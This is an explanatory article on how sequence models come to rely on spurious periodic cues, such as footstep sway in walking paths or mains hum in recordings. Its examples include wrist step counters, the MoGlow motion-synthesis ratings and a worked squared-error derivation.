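# Spurious periodic cues in sequence models: how models come to depend on them and fail when they disappear

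## Background: shortcuts, rhythms and changed data

A spurious periodic cue is a repeating pattern in a model's input that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in some other data. Sequence models are programs whose input or output is an ordered series, such as sensor readings, audio or the poses of a body over time. Training adjusts the numbers inside such a model until its average error over a set of examples is small. If a rhythm in those examples helps reduce the error, the model may come to depend on it and then perform poorly on inputs that lack it. This can happen to models that animate a walking figure, because footsteps leave a slight sway in the path the figure follows, and to forecasting models whose training data contain a single seasonal pattern.

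### Counting steps from the wrist

A wrist step counter does a simple version of a sequence model's job. It takes a long series of acceleration readings and outputs a running count of steps. Because the sensor is far from the feet, it detects steps only indirectly, largely through the swing of the arm. This works well in steady walking. *Step Counting*, a review of such devices, cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which three wrist devices had errors of 1.5 to 9.6 percent on a treadmill.

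The same three products did much worse when people sat folding laundry for five minutes, logging roughly 90 to 180 steps, according to *Validity of Consumer Activity Monitors and an Algorithm Using Smartphone Data*. By contrast, *Consumer Wearable Devices for Activity Monitoring Among Individuals After a Stroke* found that two fitness trackers badly undercounted steps when people walked with a rollator, a wheeled walking frame. Its discussion mentions slow walking and limited arm swing.

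None of these studies shows that a trained model produced the step counts. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* reports that early wrist devices used simple thresholds on the acceleration signal, which a programmer can write by hand. The example therefore illustrates the problem but is not evidence about learning. A device that uses the arm's rhythm to count steps will count too many when the arm moves without the feet, and too few when the feet move without the arm.

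### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call a rule of this kind a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Their toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the experimenters removed the link between position and shape, because it had learned to use only position. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the network could not have inferred from the training data that shape was the intended criterion, since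 position fitted those data just as well.

The change between the two sets of pictures is a distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is given later. A distribution here covers which inputs occur, how often, and which answers go with them. Researchers call data from the training distribution "in-distribution" and data from a different one "out-of-distribution".

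Ordinary overfitting is a different fault from reliance on a shortcut, and developers usually catch it sooner. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its particular training examples, so it does badly on held-out data, the examples from the same source that developers set aside before training. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on held-out data because the shortcut is present there too. Suppose a laboratory's equipment leaves an electrical hum in every recording of one type of patient. A model that has memorised the individual recordings will fail on new patients from that laboratory, but one that relies on the hum will keep working until it is given recordings made without that hum.

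Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, later built on this foundation with a taxonomy that distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts, two terms often used interchangeably. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Finding a spurious rhythm in a dataset therefore does not show that a model trained on it depends on that rhythm.

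The taxonomy also sorts spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations hold outside the dataset too, such as water birds spending more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data was gathered. The sway of a walking body is world-induced, since people sway wherever they are filmed, while the laboratory's hum is sampling-induced. The origin affects whether more data would help, because recordings from other buildings would dilute the hum, but more recordings of ordinary walkers would still contain the sway.

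Most of what researchers know about shortcuts comes from images. Steinmann and colleagues list 29 datasets with deliberate or documented spurious correlations, and only one consists of sensor readings over time. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, still described shortcut behaviour in time series as under-explored.

### Frequency, phase and spectrum

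The simplest rhythm is a sine wave, which rises and falls smoothly for ever:

x(t) = A sin(2πft + φ)

Here t is time in seconds and A is the amplitude, the height of the wave. The frequency f is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz). The phase is the position within the current cycle, often given as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, and φ sets the phase at t = 0.

When a person walks at two steps a second, their body bobs up and down once per step, at 2 Hz. It also sways once to the left and once to the right every two steps, at 1 Hz. If the left foot lands at phase 0 of the sway, the right foot lands near 180 degrees. You can therefore tell which foot comes next from the phase of the sway, but only the pace from its frequency.

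Real signals mix many waves, and a spectrum shows how strong each frequency is. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of test datasets for models that face distribution shift, includes signals with a frequency of either 7 or 9 Hz, in half-second stretches. Each stretch holds three and a half cycles of the slower wave or four and a half of the faster one, which are hard to tell apart by eye if the signal is noisy. In the spectrum of the full-length signal, the two frequencies are separate peaks. Mains electricity also leaves a clear mark on recordings of brain activity from the scalp. *ICLabel* (2019), a tool that classifies the components of such recordings, describes this line noise as power concentrated at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the local standard.

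The usual plot shows the strength of each frequency but not its phase. If a steady sway shifts by half a cycle, so that left becomes right, the plot stays the same.

### What a rhythm can give away

The mere presence of a periodic cue can give a model information. The hum in the laboratory is an example. If only one group of patients sat in the badly wired room, a model can tell the groups apart by the 50 Hz peak alone. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) reports a similar experiment with recordings of spoken digits. The experimenters added noise only to the zeros and trained a classifier on the result. It then labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit the speaker had said. The noise was pink noise, a random hiss that is stronger at low frequencies, so the classifier relied on the presence of a cue that was not periodic.

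Sometimes the rhythm is always present and its frequency carries the information, as tempo does in music. A stamping press is a less obvious case. Steinmann and colleagues describe models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal parts from sensor readings and gave more weight to production speed than to the forces on the metal. A press repeats its stroke, so its speed amounts to a frequency, and in that dataset speed and quality happened to be correlated.

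Phase is the subtlest of the three. A walker's sway may have the same strength and frequency throughout a recording, so that neither its presence nor its frequency distinguishes one moment from the next. Its phase still does, because it changes continuously and marks which foot is about to land. This is of little use to a model that gives one label to a whole recording, but very useful to a model that must produce a body pose at every instant. The same sway can also provide all three cues at once. Its presence separates walking from standing, its frequency gives the pace, and its phase shows which foot is about to land.

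### How the cue fails

The simplest way a cue can fail is by disappearing. The new building has no hum, or the walker holds a walking frame and so stops swinging their arms. A model that also learned to use other evidence may fall back on it, but one that learned only the cue, like the network with the stars and moons, has nothing else to use.

A cue can also remain but change frequency. If the hum detector is moved from a country with 50 Hz mains to one with 60 Hz, a rule tuned narrowly to 50 Hz detects no peak, although the hum is just as loud. For a rule that depends on phase, the phase difference grows over time. If a model is fixed to the 1 Hz sway of its training data but the walker sways at 1.25 Hz, the two drift apart by a quarter of a cycle every second. After two seconds the model has left and right reversed, and after four it is briefly correct again.

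The worst case is a reversal, in which the cue keeps its old frequency but now goes with the opposite answer. If the hospital moves its healthy volunteers into the badly wired room, for example, the hum leads the model to the wrong answer. A model that loses its cue may have to guess, but a reversed cue can push its accuracy well below chance. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) illustrates this with two simple classifiers. One uses an irrelevant feature and classifies every training point correctly, while the other makes two training errors. When the irrelevant feature's correlation with the answer reverses, the first classifier gets every test point wrong and the second gets every one right.

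Partial versions of this failure are probably more common than a clean reversal. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed target sounds such as coughing with quieter backgrounds such as sirens or church bells, then tested models that must recognise a class of sound from one or five examples. In the harder condition, they reassigned the backgrounds so that the same one could accompany several different targets. Accuracy fell severely for many methods, although every recording still contained its target sound.

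### When a rhythm counts as spurious

Many models should use rhythm. Heart-rate monitors and tempo estimators, for example, can't work without it. Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task, as Steinmann and colleagues stress in their bird example: when the task is to classify habitats, a model should rely on the water in the background, and the bird becomes a distraction.

A stricter rule from statistics, which counts any correlation without a causal link as spurious, excludes too much. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. Both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. Yet a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night might do fairly well, and could continue to do so as long as the moon's orbit didn't change.

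Few researchers apply the causal rule. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 used it. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation generalises to new data. Other criteria were whether the correlation was relevant to the task (104 papers), whether using it did harm (80) and whether a human would use it (53). Some papers combined several criteria. Generalisation is the natural criterion for rhythms, but authors rarely specify which new data they mean. No correlation holds under every conceivable shift, so requiring complete generality would make all correlations spurious. To call a rhythm spurious, one has to name the shift, such as the same walk along a smoothed path or the same patient in another building.

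Even when the shift is specified, a drop in accuracy is not enough to show that a model learned a shortcut, because the task itself may have become harder or impossible. If the model depended on the rhythm even though the same input contained other information that would have kept working after the shift, the rhythm was a spurious cue and the model had learned a shortcut.

Two formal definitions in the literature capture parts of this. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, compare the learned solution θₛ with an intended solution θ* that works on both distributions. With L for average error, θₛ is a shortcut if

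L_in(θₛ) ≈ L_in(θ*) and L_out(θₛ) ≫ L_out(θ*)

In words, the two perform about equally well on the training distribution, but the shortcut performs far worse on the shifted one. The definition assumes that θ* exists. The original paper's example from sequences is a driving model that learns to repeat its previous action, because a human driver's successive actions are nearly always alike. After stopping at a red light, the car may stay there when the light turns green, even though the camera image includes the light, which is a better cue.

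Tanaka and colleagues split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it carries none after deployment. Read strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, where shape alone determines the answer and so position adds no information. The definition by Wen and colleagues excludes cues that greatly improve training accuracy. Periodic cues can be of either kind, which is a reason to prefer the plainer question about available information.

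Tanaka and colleagues show how to put a number on the answer, though their problem involves no rhythm. They predicted how well certain optimisation algorithms would perform from numerical features of the problems to be solved. They then distorted the test problems by stretching and squeezing the scale used to score candidate solutions, while keeping the scores in the same order. The algorithms use only that order, so they behaved exactly as before, but some of the features changed. On the distorted problems, the R² of a model with all the features fell from 0.85 to 0.23, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. A second model, restricted to features that the distortion cannot alter, scored 0.45 before and after. The first model had those features too, yet it scored lower than the second after the distortion. The restricted model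 was more robust but much less accurate on the undistorted problems.

As a related precaution, *WOODS* supplies both a dataset with a planted spurious cue and a clean version that contains only the 7 and 9 Hz signals. The clean version is used to check that a model can learn the intended task at all.

A cue's strength in training does not determine whether it is spurious. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as non-predictive of the answer. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and the objection seems right for rhythms. If a hum is present in every patient's recording and in no volunteer's, it predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the training data, but it is still spurious if the model could have used the brain signal instead.

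A step counter's two kinds of error, counting phantom steps and missing real ones, can have different causes. In everyday activities, *Validity of Consumer Activity Monitors and an Algorithm Using Smartphone Data* found average errors of 200 to 860 percent at the wrist and better accuracy at the hip and ankle. Good information about steps was therefore available on the body, but not necessarily at the wrist. Folding laundry and walking may well differ in ways that a wrist sensor could detect, in which case the phantom steps come from a poor rule. But if a person's hands rest on a rollator, the wrist may hardly move in time with the feet, and a rule that uses only wrist data might then be unable to detect the missing steps, however good it is.

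## Motion synthesis: walking models and the rhythm of footsteps

Animation software often has to make a character walk along a path supplied by the user, with a model filling in the movements of the arms, legs and trunk. Henter, Alexanderson and Beskow (2020) compared several such models for a human figure and for a dog in *MoGlow*. Two of the models produced much less natural walking along artificial paths than along paths recorded from real people and dogs. The researchers suspected that these two relied on traces of footsteps in the recorded paths.

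The preprint of *MoGlow* (Henter, Alexanderson and Beskow, 2019) compared the method only with recordings and with a variant that generates a whole clip at once. On a scale from 1 to 5, average naturalness ratings were 4.05 for the recordings, 3.68 for the main model and 3.66 for the variant. The 2020 paper added the artificial paths, and the models that did badly on them, to the comparison.

### From a walker's hips to three numbers

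The training data came from motion capture, which records the positions of a performer's joints many times a second. Henter and colleagues pooled three collections of people walking, running and sidestepping on flat ground, and used a separate half-hour of dog movement. They reduced all the data to 20 frames per second and cut it into four-second clips. Each pose consists of three coordinates per joint, which gives 63 numbers for a human's 21 joints and 81 for the dog's 27.

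For each frame, a model gets a control signal of three numbers: the character's forward movement, sideways movement and rotation since the previous frame. Adding up these changes gives the path of the root, a reference point on the ground beneath the character. The software places the root exactly on that path, so a poor model can't change where the character goes. It can, however, produce leg movements that don't match the path, which makes the feet slide along the ground.

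An animator can draw a path, but for a recorded walk the researchers had to compute one from the body. They projected the hips' position onto the floor and smoothed it with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each point with an average of its neighbours, with the nearest ones counting most. They called this filtering essential for the models to work with the smooth signals that an artist or a game controller provides. Evidently they already expected the sway of the hips to cause trouble, and the filter removed some of it before training.

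Such a filter weakens a rhythm without deleting it. If σ is the width of the filter in seconds (the standard deviation of its bell curve), a wave of frequency f keeps this fraction of its amplitude:

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

For example, a sway of 1 Hz keeps 29 percent of its amplitude when σ is a quarter of a second, but less than 1 percent when σ is half a second. The filter does not shift the wave in time, so whatever remains still has the right phase. The control signal consists of changes in position, so the relevant quantity is the speed of the sway. Hips that move 2 cm to either side once a second reach a sideways speed of about 12.6 cm per second. The narrower filter would leave about 3.7 cm per second, which a network could plausibly pick up, while the wider filter would leave almost nothing.

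Footsteps leave an oscillation in the paths of real pedestrians. *Spontaneous gait synchronisation in the wild* (2025) isolated it by smoothing each track with a window wide enough to flatten the oscillation, then measuring how far the original track deviated to either side of the smoothed one.

Henter and colleagues also added mirror images of the recordings to their training set. This would not break the link between sway and footsteps, because mirroring both swaps the feet and reverses the sway.

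### The competing models

The simplest competitor was a recurrent neural network (RNN) that converted the control signal directly into poses. An RNN processes a sequence one frame at a time and carries a memory from each frame to the next. Its training minimised the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the model's output and the recorded pose. This leads to mean collapse, in which the output tends towards the average of the possible poses. In a later talk, *Move over, MSE!*, Henter (2021) illustrated the problem with a die, whose average roll is 3.5 although no face shows 3.5. Similarly, averaging a left step and a right step gives a pose that no walker adopts.

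Henter also described a path as a weak control signal, because many different movements fit it. Speech, by contrast, is a strong signal for lip movement. Walking becomes highly predictable only if the model has both the path and something like the gait phase. A recorded path with a little sway left in it would fall somewhere in between, making it a stronger signal than a hand-drawn path.

The second competitor was a variational autoencoder (VAE), based on earlier work that generated head movements from speech. During training, one part of a VAE compresses each recorded sequence, here into two numbers, and another part reconstructs the poses from those numbers and the control signal. To make new motion, the program draws the two numbers at random. Different draws can produce different movements for the same control signal, but training still favors reconstructions with low squared error, so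 mean collapse can still occur. The VAE in this study processed the path in both directions, so it could use the path's later course, while the RNN could use only the present and the past.

MoGlow is a normalising flow, a network that starts from random numbers and reshapes them into a pose through a series of reversible steps. In each of its 16 steps, half of the numbers pass through unchanged and help to determine how the network scales and shifts the other half. Because the steps also run backwards, the training program can calculate exactly how probable the model makes each recorded pose, and adjust the model to make it more probable. The model thus learns a whole distribution over the next pose:

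p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁₀, …, xₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁₀, …, cₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here x stands for the poses, c for the control signal and h for a recurrent memory. MoGlow draws one pose from this distribution, adds it to the history and repeats this for the next frame. This reuse of a model's own recent output is called autoregressive feedback, and neither the RNN nor the VAE had it. It lets MoGlow time footsteps without cues from the path. If the last ten poses, which cover half a second, show the left leg swinging forwards, the next pose can continue the swing.

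To find out which parts of MoGlow mattered, the researchers trained three altered versions on the human data. The first had no autoregressive feedback, the second had a history of one frame instead of ten, and the third was trained without data dropout, a technique that hides past poses from the model during training. They also compared MoGlow with two specialised systems, QuaterNet for the human figure and a mode-adaptive network for the dog.

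### The ratings

Crowdworkers watched four-second clips of a stick figure and rated its motion from 1 (completely unnatural) to 5 (completely natural). The recorded paths, 20 for the human and 8 for the dog, came from motion capture excluded from the training data. The synthetic paths, 7 for the human and 10 for the dog, covered a range of speeds and directions and had no corresponding recorded motion.

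To catch careless raters, Henter and colleagues mixed in bad animations from early in training. They excluded anyone who gave one of these a 4 or a 5, or who gave recorded motion a 1. That left 3,550 ratings for the human figure and 4,289 for the dog, with 8 to 60 per clip.

| Source of the motion | Human, recorded paths | Human, synthetic paths | Dog, recorded paths | Dog, synthetic paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
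| Motion capture | 4.27 | – | 4.25 | – |
| RNN | 3.10 | 1.9 | 2.81 | 1.14 |
| VAE | 3.95 | 3.1 | 3.55 | 2.14 |
| MoGlow | 4.17 | 4.0 | 3.71 | 3.57 |
| MoGlow without data dropout | 3.66 | 2.1 | – | – |
| MoGlow without autoregressive feedback | 2.86 | 3.2 | – | – |
| MoGlow with one frame of history | 3.87 | 3.9 | – | – |
| QuaterNet | 4.21 | – | – | – |
| Mode-adaptive network | – | – | – | 3.78 |

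On synthetic paths, the RNN's rating fell by 1.2 points for the human and by almost 1.7 for the dog, where it was close to the lowest possible. The VAE's rating fell by about 0.9 and 1.4, and MoGlow's fell by less than 0.2 in both cases.

The VAE's failure is the more interesting of the two because the model had looked good on recorded paths. On those paths, the researchers found no significant difference between the VAE and MoGlow for the dog, and the VAE is not among the models they list as significantly worse for the human figure. On synthetic paths, MoGlow was significantly better than the VAE for both the dog and the human. A developer who had tested the two models only on held-out recordings would have had little warning of this difference.

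### The footfall hypothesis

Henter and colleagues hypothesized that the RNN and the VAE depended on footfall cues, meaning traces of the stepping rhythm in the control signal. Their example was "residual periodicity in the root-node motion", which the synthetic signals lacked.

The proposed mechanism is that the model uses the phase of the sway to choose the leading leg. This lets it produce a definite stride, which reduces the squared error in training. A perfectly even path provides no phase, so left-leg and right-leg strides become equally likely. The output then drifts towards their average, in which the legs hardly move. The root still advances, so the figure floats along its path.

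The study's footstep counts also fit this account. Henter and colleagues counted the steps in motion that the models generated for recorded paths, by finding intervals in which a foot was nearly still. Real people took 297 steps, MoGlow and the VAE 278 each, and the RNN 328. The RNN had no past poses to continue and no random input that could determine which foot moved. Either something in the recorded control signal triggered the steps, or the network had learned to produce a rhythm from its memory alone. The second is less likely because the RNN was trained on squared error, which is on average higher for a stride at the wrong moment than for no stride.

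This evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers compared the number and duration of the steps but not their timing. The RNN may have stepped at the wrong moments. Its feet also slid. To find 95 percent of its steps, the researchers had to count a foot as still at speeds up to 8 cm per second, compared with 5 cm per second for real people and MoGlow. They made these measurements only for recorded paths, so the ratings are the only published evidence of how the models moved on synthetic paths.

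### Running in place

The version of MoGlow without data dropout lost more than the RNN did on the human figure's synthetic paths, falling from 3.66 to 2.1. It probably had a different fault, which was that it relied too heavily on its autoregressive feedback, a much better source of information about the gait than any sway in the path. Early MoGlow models often walked or ran on the spot when the control signal specified no movement.

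This happens because successive poses are so alike. At 20 frames per second, the previous pose is a good guess at the next one, so training can produce a model that continues the earlier motion and makes little use of the control signal. The driving model that stays at a green light because it repeats its previous action has much the same problem. The fault may not show on most recorded paths, since someone who was walking a moment ago is usually still walking.

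Data dropout counteracts this by randomly blanking out some of the past poses each time the model predicts a pose during training, while leaving the control signal complete. Because the latest pose may be missing, the control signal becomes more useful for prediction. At a dropout rate of 50 percent, the newest surviving pose is on average two frames old. At the 95 percent rate that Henter and colleagues chose for their main model, all ten past poses are missing about 60 percent of the time, if each is dropped independently. The researchers found that running in place disappeared at rates of 50 percent and above. After training, the model receives the full pose history.

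Dropout also helped with a second problem. During training, the past poses come from recordings, but in use they are the model's own output, including its errors. Henter and colleagues noticed in the preprint that early models tended to settle into a static pose when generating several seconds of motion, and that this virtually stopped once they introduced dropout. They had lowered the frame rate from 120 to 20 per second partly for a related reason, since frames further apart in time have less in common.

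The right amount of dropout varies. A rate of 100 percent removes all autoregressive feedback, and on recorded paths that version of MoGlow got the lowest human rating, 2.86. For a more varied collection of movements, Henter and colleagues found that 60 percent gave smooth motion that still followed the control signal. *Walk Like This* (2026) describes a model for physically simulated characters that uses a much milder version, setting past motion to zero with a probability of 0.15.

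Data dropout was meant to stop MoGlow from ignoring the control signal, not from misusing it. Because dropout made past poses less reliable during training, it should have encouraged the model to rely more on any footfall cue in the path. Yet the full model did almost as well without such a cue, perhaps because it could always use its own recent poses when generating motion.

### How well the evidence supports the hypothesis

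A steep fall in ratings on synthetic paths does not by itself show that a model depended on footsteps, because the version without data dropout had autoregressive feedback and still did so badly. The researchers attributed one such fall to poor control and the others to missing footfall cues, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

The synthetic paths differed from the recorded ones in more than rhythm. A large fraction of the synthetic human paths called for walking sideways, walking backwards or standing still, so the researchers left QuaterNet out of that part of the test. In the preprint, Henter and colleagues say that very few of the original recordings contained backward or sideways walking, so they added time-reversed copies. Standing still was difficult even for the best models, and Henter later called it the most challenging control input. The RNN and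 the VAE may therefore have done badly partly because the movements were unfamiliar or hard.

Recorded paths also contain changes of speed and direction, which may help a model place its steps because people tend to start, stop and turn in particular ways. If the RNN had learned to time its steps from these changes, it could have failed on synthetic paths that lacked them, even if the Gaussian filter had erased the sway completely. It would still have depended on cues in the path, but not on periodic ones.

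Each model's average rating for the human figure on synthetic paths comes from only seven clips. Many people rated them, so the margins of error are moderate, at 0.2 to 0.3 points. But those margins cover only how raters judged these seven clips, and another seven paths might have given a different average. Ratings for the RNN and the VAE also fell with the dog, which has a very different body and was tested on ten other paths. The dog results make it more likely that both models are weak on synthetic paths, but don't show why.

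The version of MoGlow without autoregressive feedback is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Like the RNN and the VAE, it received no past poses, so it should have used any sway in the path and done worse without it. Instead, its rating rose from 2.86 to 3.2. The rise is within the margin of error, but there was no drop like the RNN's.

The two findings can be reconciled. This version of MoGlow sampled poses from a learned distribution, so it had no particular tendency to blend a left step with a right one. It could also retain some information about earlier poses without the explicit history, because its recurrent memory sits inside the reversible steps and takes in half of the intermediate numbers that are turned into each pose. The result therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis for the RNN and the VAE, but it does show that a model without explicit feedback can do no worse on synthetic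 paths than on recorded ones.

MoGlow also differs from the two weaker models in its size, its training objective and how it uses randomness, any of which might have contributed to its robustness. The human version has 74 million parameters, compared with about one million for the RNN and four million for the VAE. The researchers did not isolate the effect of the rhythm, which would have required removing it from the recorded paths without changing anything else, or adding a sway to the synthetic ones.

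If the RNN and the VAE did use the sway, whether that was a shortcut depends on what they were meant to produce. An even path doesn't show which foot should land next, so no model could reproduce a particular walker's exact steps from it. But an animator only needs some natural walk, and MoGlow produced one from the same control signal. By that standard, the VAE's use of the sway would come close to a shortcut as Wen and colleagues define it, since the VAE nearly matched MoGlow on recorded paths but fell well behind on synthetic ones. The RNN fits the definition less well because it was already clearly worse on the recorded paths.

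### Later motion models

We found no direct test of the footfall hypothesis in motion research from 2023 to 2026. Developers have mostly worked around the issue. Some give their models foot contacts or gait phase as an extra input, while others define the path so that it contains less of the body's sway.

*FloodDiffusion 2* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach in a model that generates motion from text and a path. The path follows an estimate of the body's centre of mass instead of the pelvis. This estimate is a weighted average of 22 joints, projected onto the ground, in which the movements of opposite limbs should largely cancel out. The model represents the pelvis separately, relative to this path, so the hips remain free to sway. Cai and colleagues also noticed that the orientation of the pelvis can fluctuate while the direction of travel stays the same, so they computed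 the character's heading from both the hips and the shoulders. The turning velocity in MoGlow's control signal may therefore also have contained a footfall cue.

In more than 21,000 recorded motions, the new path had 20.3 percent less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and 9.6 percent less curvature than the path of the pelvis. Cai and colleagues were comparing two ways of computing a path, so these figures don't show whether any model used the difference. They also don't measure the stepping rhythm itself, because much of the jerk is unrelated to footsteps.

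*Kimodo* (Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to new evidence. Its model, trained on 700 hours of motion capture, generates movement from text and from constraints such as a path. The model uses a heavily smoothed version of the pelvis path, which is almost a straight line for a simple walk, because this resembles the paths that users draw. To test this choice, Rempe and colleagues trained another version on the unsmoothed path. The average speed of feet that should have been still rose from 3.87 to 4.39 cm per second. However, this motion was generated from text alone, with no path given, so the increase cannot be explained by a path that lacked the rhythm of footsteps. Rempe and colleagues suggest that the pelvis moves too unsteadily to be a good reference point for the other joints.

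Rempe and colleagues found that, with constraints from recorded motion, the unsmoothed version was about as accurate as the main model. But when they had it walk along a straight line, it produced a gait like that of someone sneaking or an old person. The model in the MoGlow study also coped with recorded paths and behaved oddly on an ideal one, but here the researchers had a version with a smoothed path for comparison. They describe the effect without ratings or counts.

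The cause also seems to be different. Under the footfall hypothesis, a model cannot time its steps without the phase of the sway. The unsmoothed version of Kimodo still took steps, but its hips moved little from side to side, which kept them closer to a straight line. In its training data the path was the path of the pelvis, and a person whose pelvis travels in a straight line may well walk like that. The model followed its instructions correctly, but the user had meant the line as a path for the whole character, not for its hips.

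## Theory: why training favours a periodic cue

If a walker's path contains a trace of footsteps, training on squared error favours using it, whatever the model's architecture. A few lines of algebra show why, and also predict that the legs will stop swinging when the trace disappears. It is harder to explain why models sometimes depend on a cue that adds no new information. Several theories address that question, but none deals specifically with periodic cues.

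### The best guess is an average

Suppose a model receives an input x and must predict a quantity Y, such as how far the left foot is in front of the hips. The same x can occur with several values of Y. Call their average m (the conditional mean, E[Y | x]) and the model's prediction g. The error is then

Y − g = (Y − m) + (m − g)

Now square this and average over all cases with the same x. The cross term vanishes because Y − m averages to zero, which leaves

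E[(Y − g)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (m − g)²

The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the error is smallest when the prediction g equals the mean m. Henter states this result for the limit of infinite data. More recordings of the same kind therefore bring a model's predictions closer to the average pose.

The smallest achievable error is the average of Var(Y | x), so a model can lower its error by using any input that narrows the range of likely answers. The formula does not depend on whether that input will still be present after training.

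The same averaging occurs in forecasting. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared large forecasting models trained with different losses. Those trained on a regression loss tended towards the mean or median of the possible futures. Models that predicted discrete values, using the cross-entropy loss common in classification, showed this tendency much less. Changing the loss can thus stop a model from blending left and right steps, but training still favours using a cue, because even a model that learns a whole distribution, as MoGlow does, fits its training data better when a cue narrows that distribution.

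### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Let the left foot's position relative to the hips be

y = A cos θ

where A = 30 cm and θ is the phase of the stride, with all phases equally likely. If the path gives no information about θ, the best prediction is zero, and the mean squared error is A²/2 = 450 cm². That is a typical error of about 21 cm.

Now let the sideways speed of the path contain a faint ripple in time with the foot:

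s = η cos θ + noise

The ripple's amplitude η is 1 cm per second, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.2 cm per second. For comparison, hips that sway 2 cm to either side once a second would leave a ripple of this size after a Gaussian filter about 0.36 seconds wide. The best prediction of the form ks has the gain

k = Cov(y, s) / Var(s) = Aη / (η² + 2σ²) ≈ 27.8

The model multiplies a sideways speed of 1 cm per second into a foot displacement of almost 28 cm. Its mean squared error is

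(A²/2) × 2σ² / (η² + 2σ²) ≈ 33 cm²

The cue removes 93 percent of the error. The exact conditional mean reduces the error slightly more. It is a slightly curved function of s because the foot never goes beyond 30 cm.

What happens after training depends on how the cue changes:

| Input after training | Mean squared error (cm²) | Predicted foot |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple and noise as before | 33 | Swings almost normally |
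| Noise without the ripple | 481 | Jitters around the middle |
| Constant zero | 450 | Does not move |
| Ripple reversed, same noise | 1,700 | Swings forwards when it should swing back |

When the input contains only noise, the model still applies its gain of 27.8, so the predicted foot jitters with a standard deviation of 5.6 cm and the error rises by k²σ², or 31 cm². A model that had never used the cue would do better. A path drawn by an animator has neither ripple nor noise, so the input is constant and the predicted foot stays in one place while the figure glides along.

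Squared error is also a poor measure of what an animator wants. A full, natural stride that starts at a random phase would have an average squared error of 900 cm², twice that of a foot that never moves.

The size of the ripple matters only relative to the noise, and a model with a memory can use a much weaker one. If the model combines 20 frames covering one full stride, the rhythm is steady and the noise is independent from frame to frame, the error falls to about 3.6 cm². A ripple a third as strong would then be enough to bring the error down to the earlier 33 cm². A cue too faint to notice in a plot of the path can therefore still be useful to a network.

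### Left and right

Some traces of footsteps would not help the model. A walker's forward speed rises and falls with each step, so twice per stride, like cos 2θ. Half a stride later, θ has increased by 180 degrees and the other foot is in front, but cos 2θ is unchanged. For any given forward speed, the two opposite foot positions are therefore equally likely, and their average is zero. The error stays at 450 cm² even if the variation in speed is free of noise and the model remembers the whole path.

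Such a model could predict when a step occurs but not which foot takes it. It could still predict movements that repeat with every step, such as the rise and fall of the hips, so the figure might bob in time with the steps while its legs barely moved.

Sideways sway and turning repeat once per stride and reverse direction between left and right steps, so they resolve the ambiguity. But if the sway lags the foot by a quarter of a cycle, a single reading is the same whether the foot is in front of the hips or equally far behind them, so the model has to detect whether the sway is rising or falling. Both the recurrent network and the variational autoencoder in the MoGlow study could do that because they processed the path as a sequence.

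A limp would complicate this, because it also causes a once-per-stride ripple in forward speed. But Henter and colleagues trained on mirrored copies of every recording. Mirroring swaps the feet but leaves forward speed unchanged, so across the training set a dip in speed would coincide equally often with either foot. The sway, however, is still a cue after mirroring.

### Foot placement and body motion

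Research on balance gives good reason to think that a body's motion contains information about its steps. For most of the time a person is walking, their centre of mass is not above the area of support (Bruijn and van Dieën, 2018, *Control of human gait stability through foot placement*). People stay upright largely by choosing where to place the next foot. They adjust the width and length of each step to the position and velocity of the centre of mass, according to *How do we tread?*, which compares walking on treadmills and ordinary floors.

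The link between the body's motion and foot placement is strong enough to predict individual steps. In *Active foot placement control ensures stable gait*, the state of the centre of mass during leg swing explained over 60 percent of the variance in sideways foot placement at normal speed and over 40 percent at slow speed. The relationship is also often simple. *Generalizability of foot placement control strategies during unperturbed and perturbed gait* describes linear mappings from the body's state earlier in the gait cycle to the position of the foot.

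Wang, De Comite and colleagues (2025), in *Human locomotor control timescales depend on the environmental context*, tested nine kinds of model on the same problem, including linear models, recurrent networks and transformers. Each model received a stretch of motion that began three strides before the foot landed. On a treadmill, the best linear model came within 3 percent of the top score. On ordinary ground, linear models using the centre of mass did 5 to 13 percent worse than the best networks, and a GRU, a type of recurrent network, did best overall.

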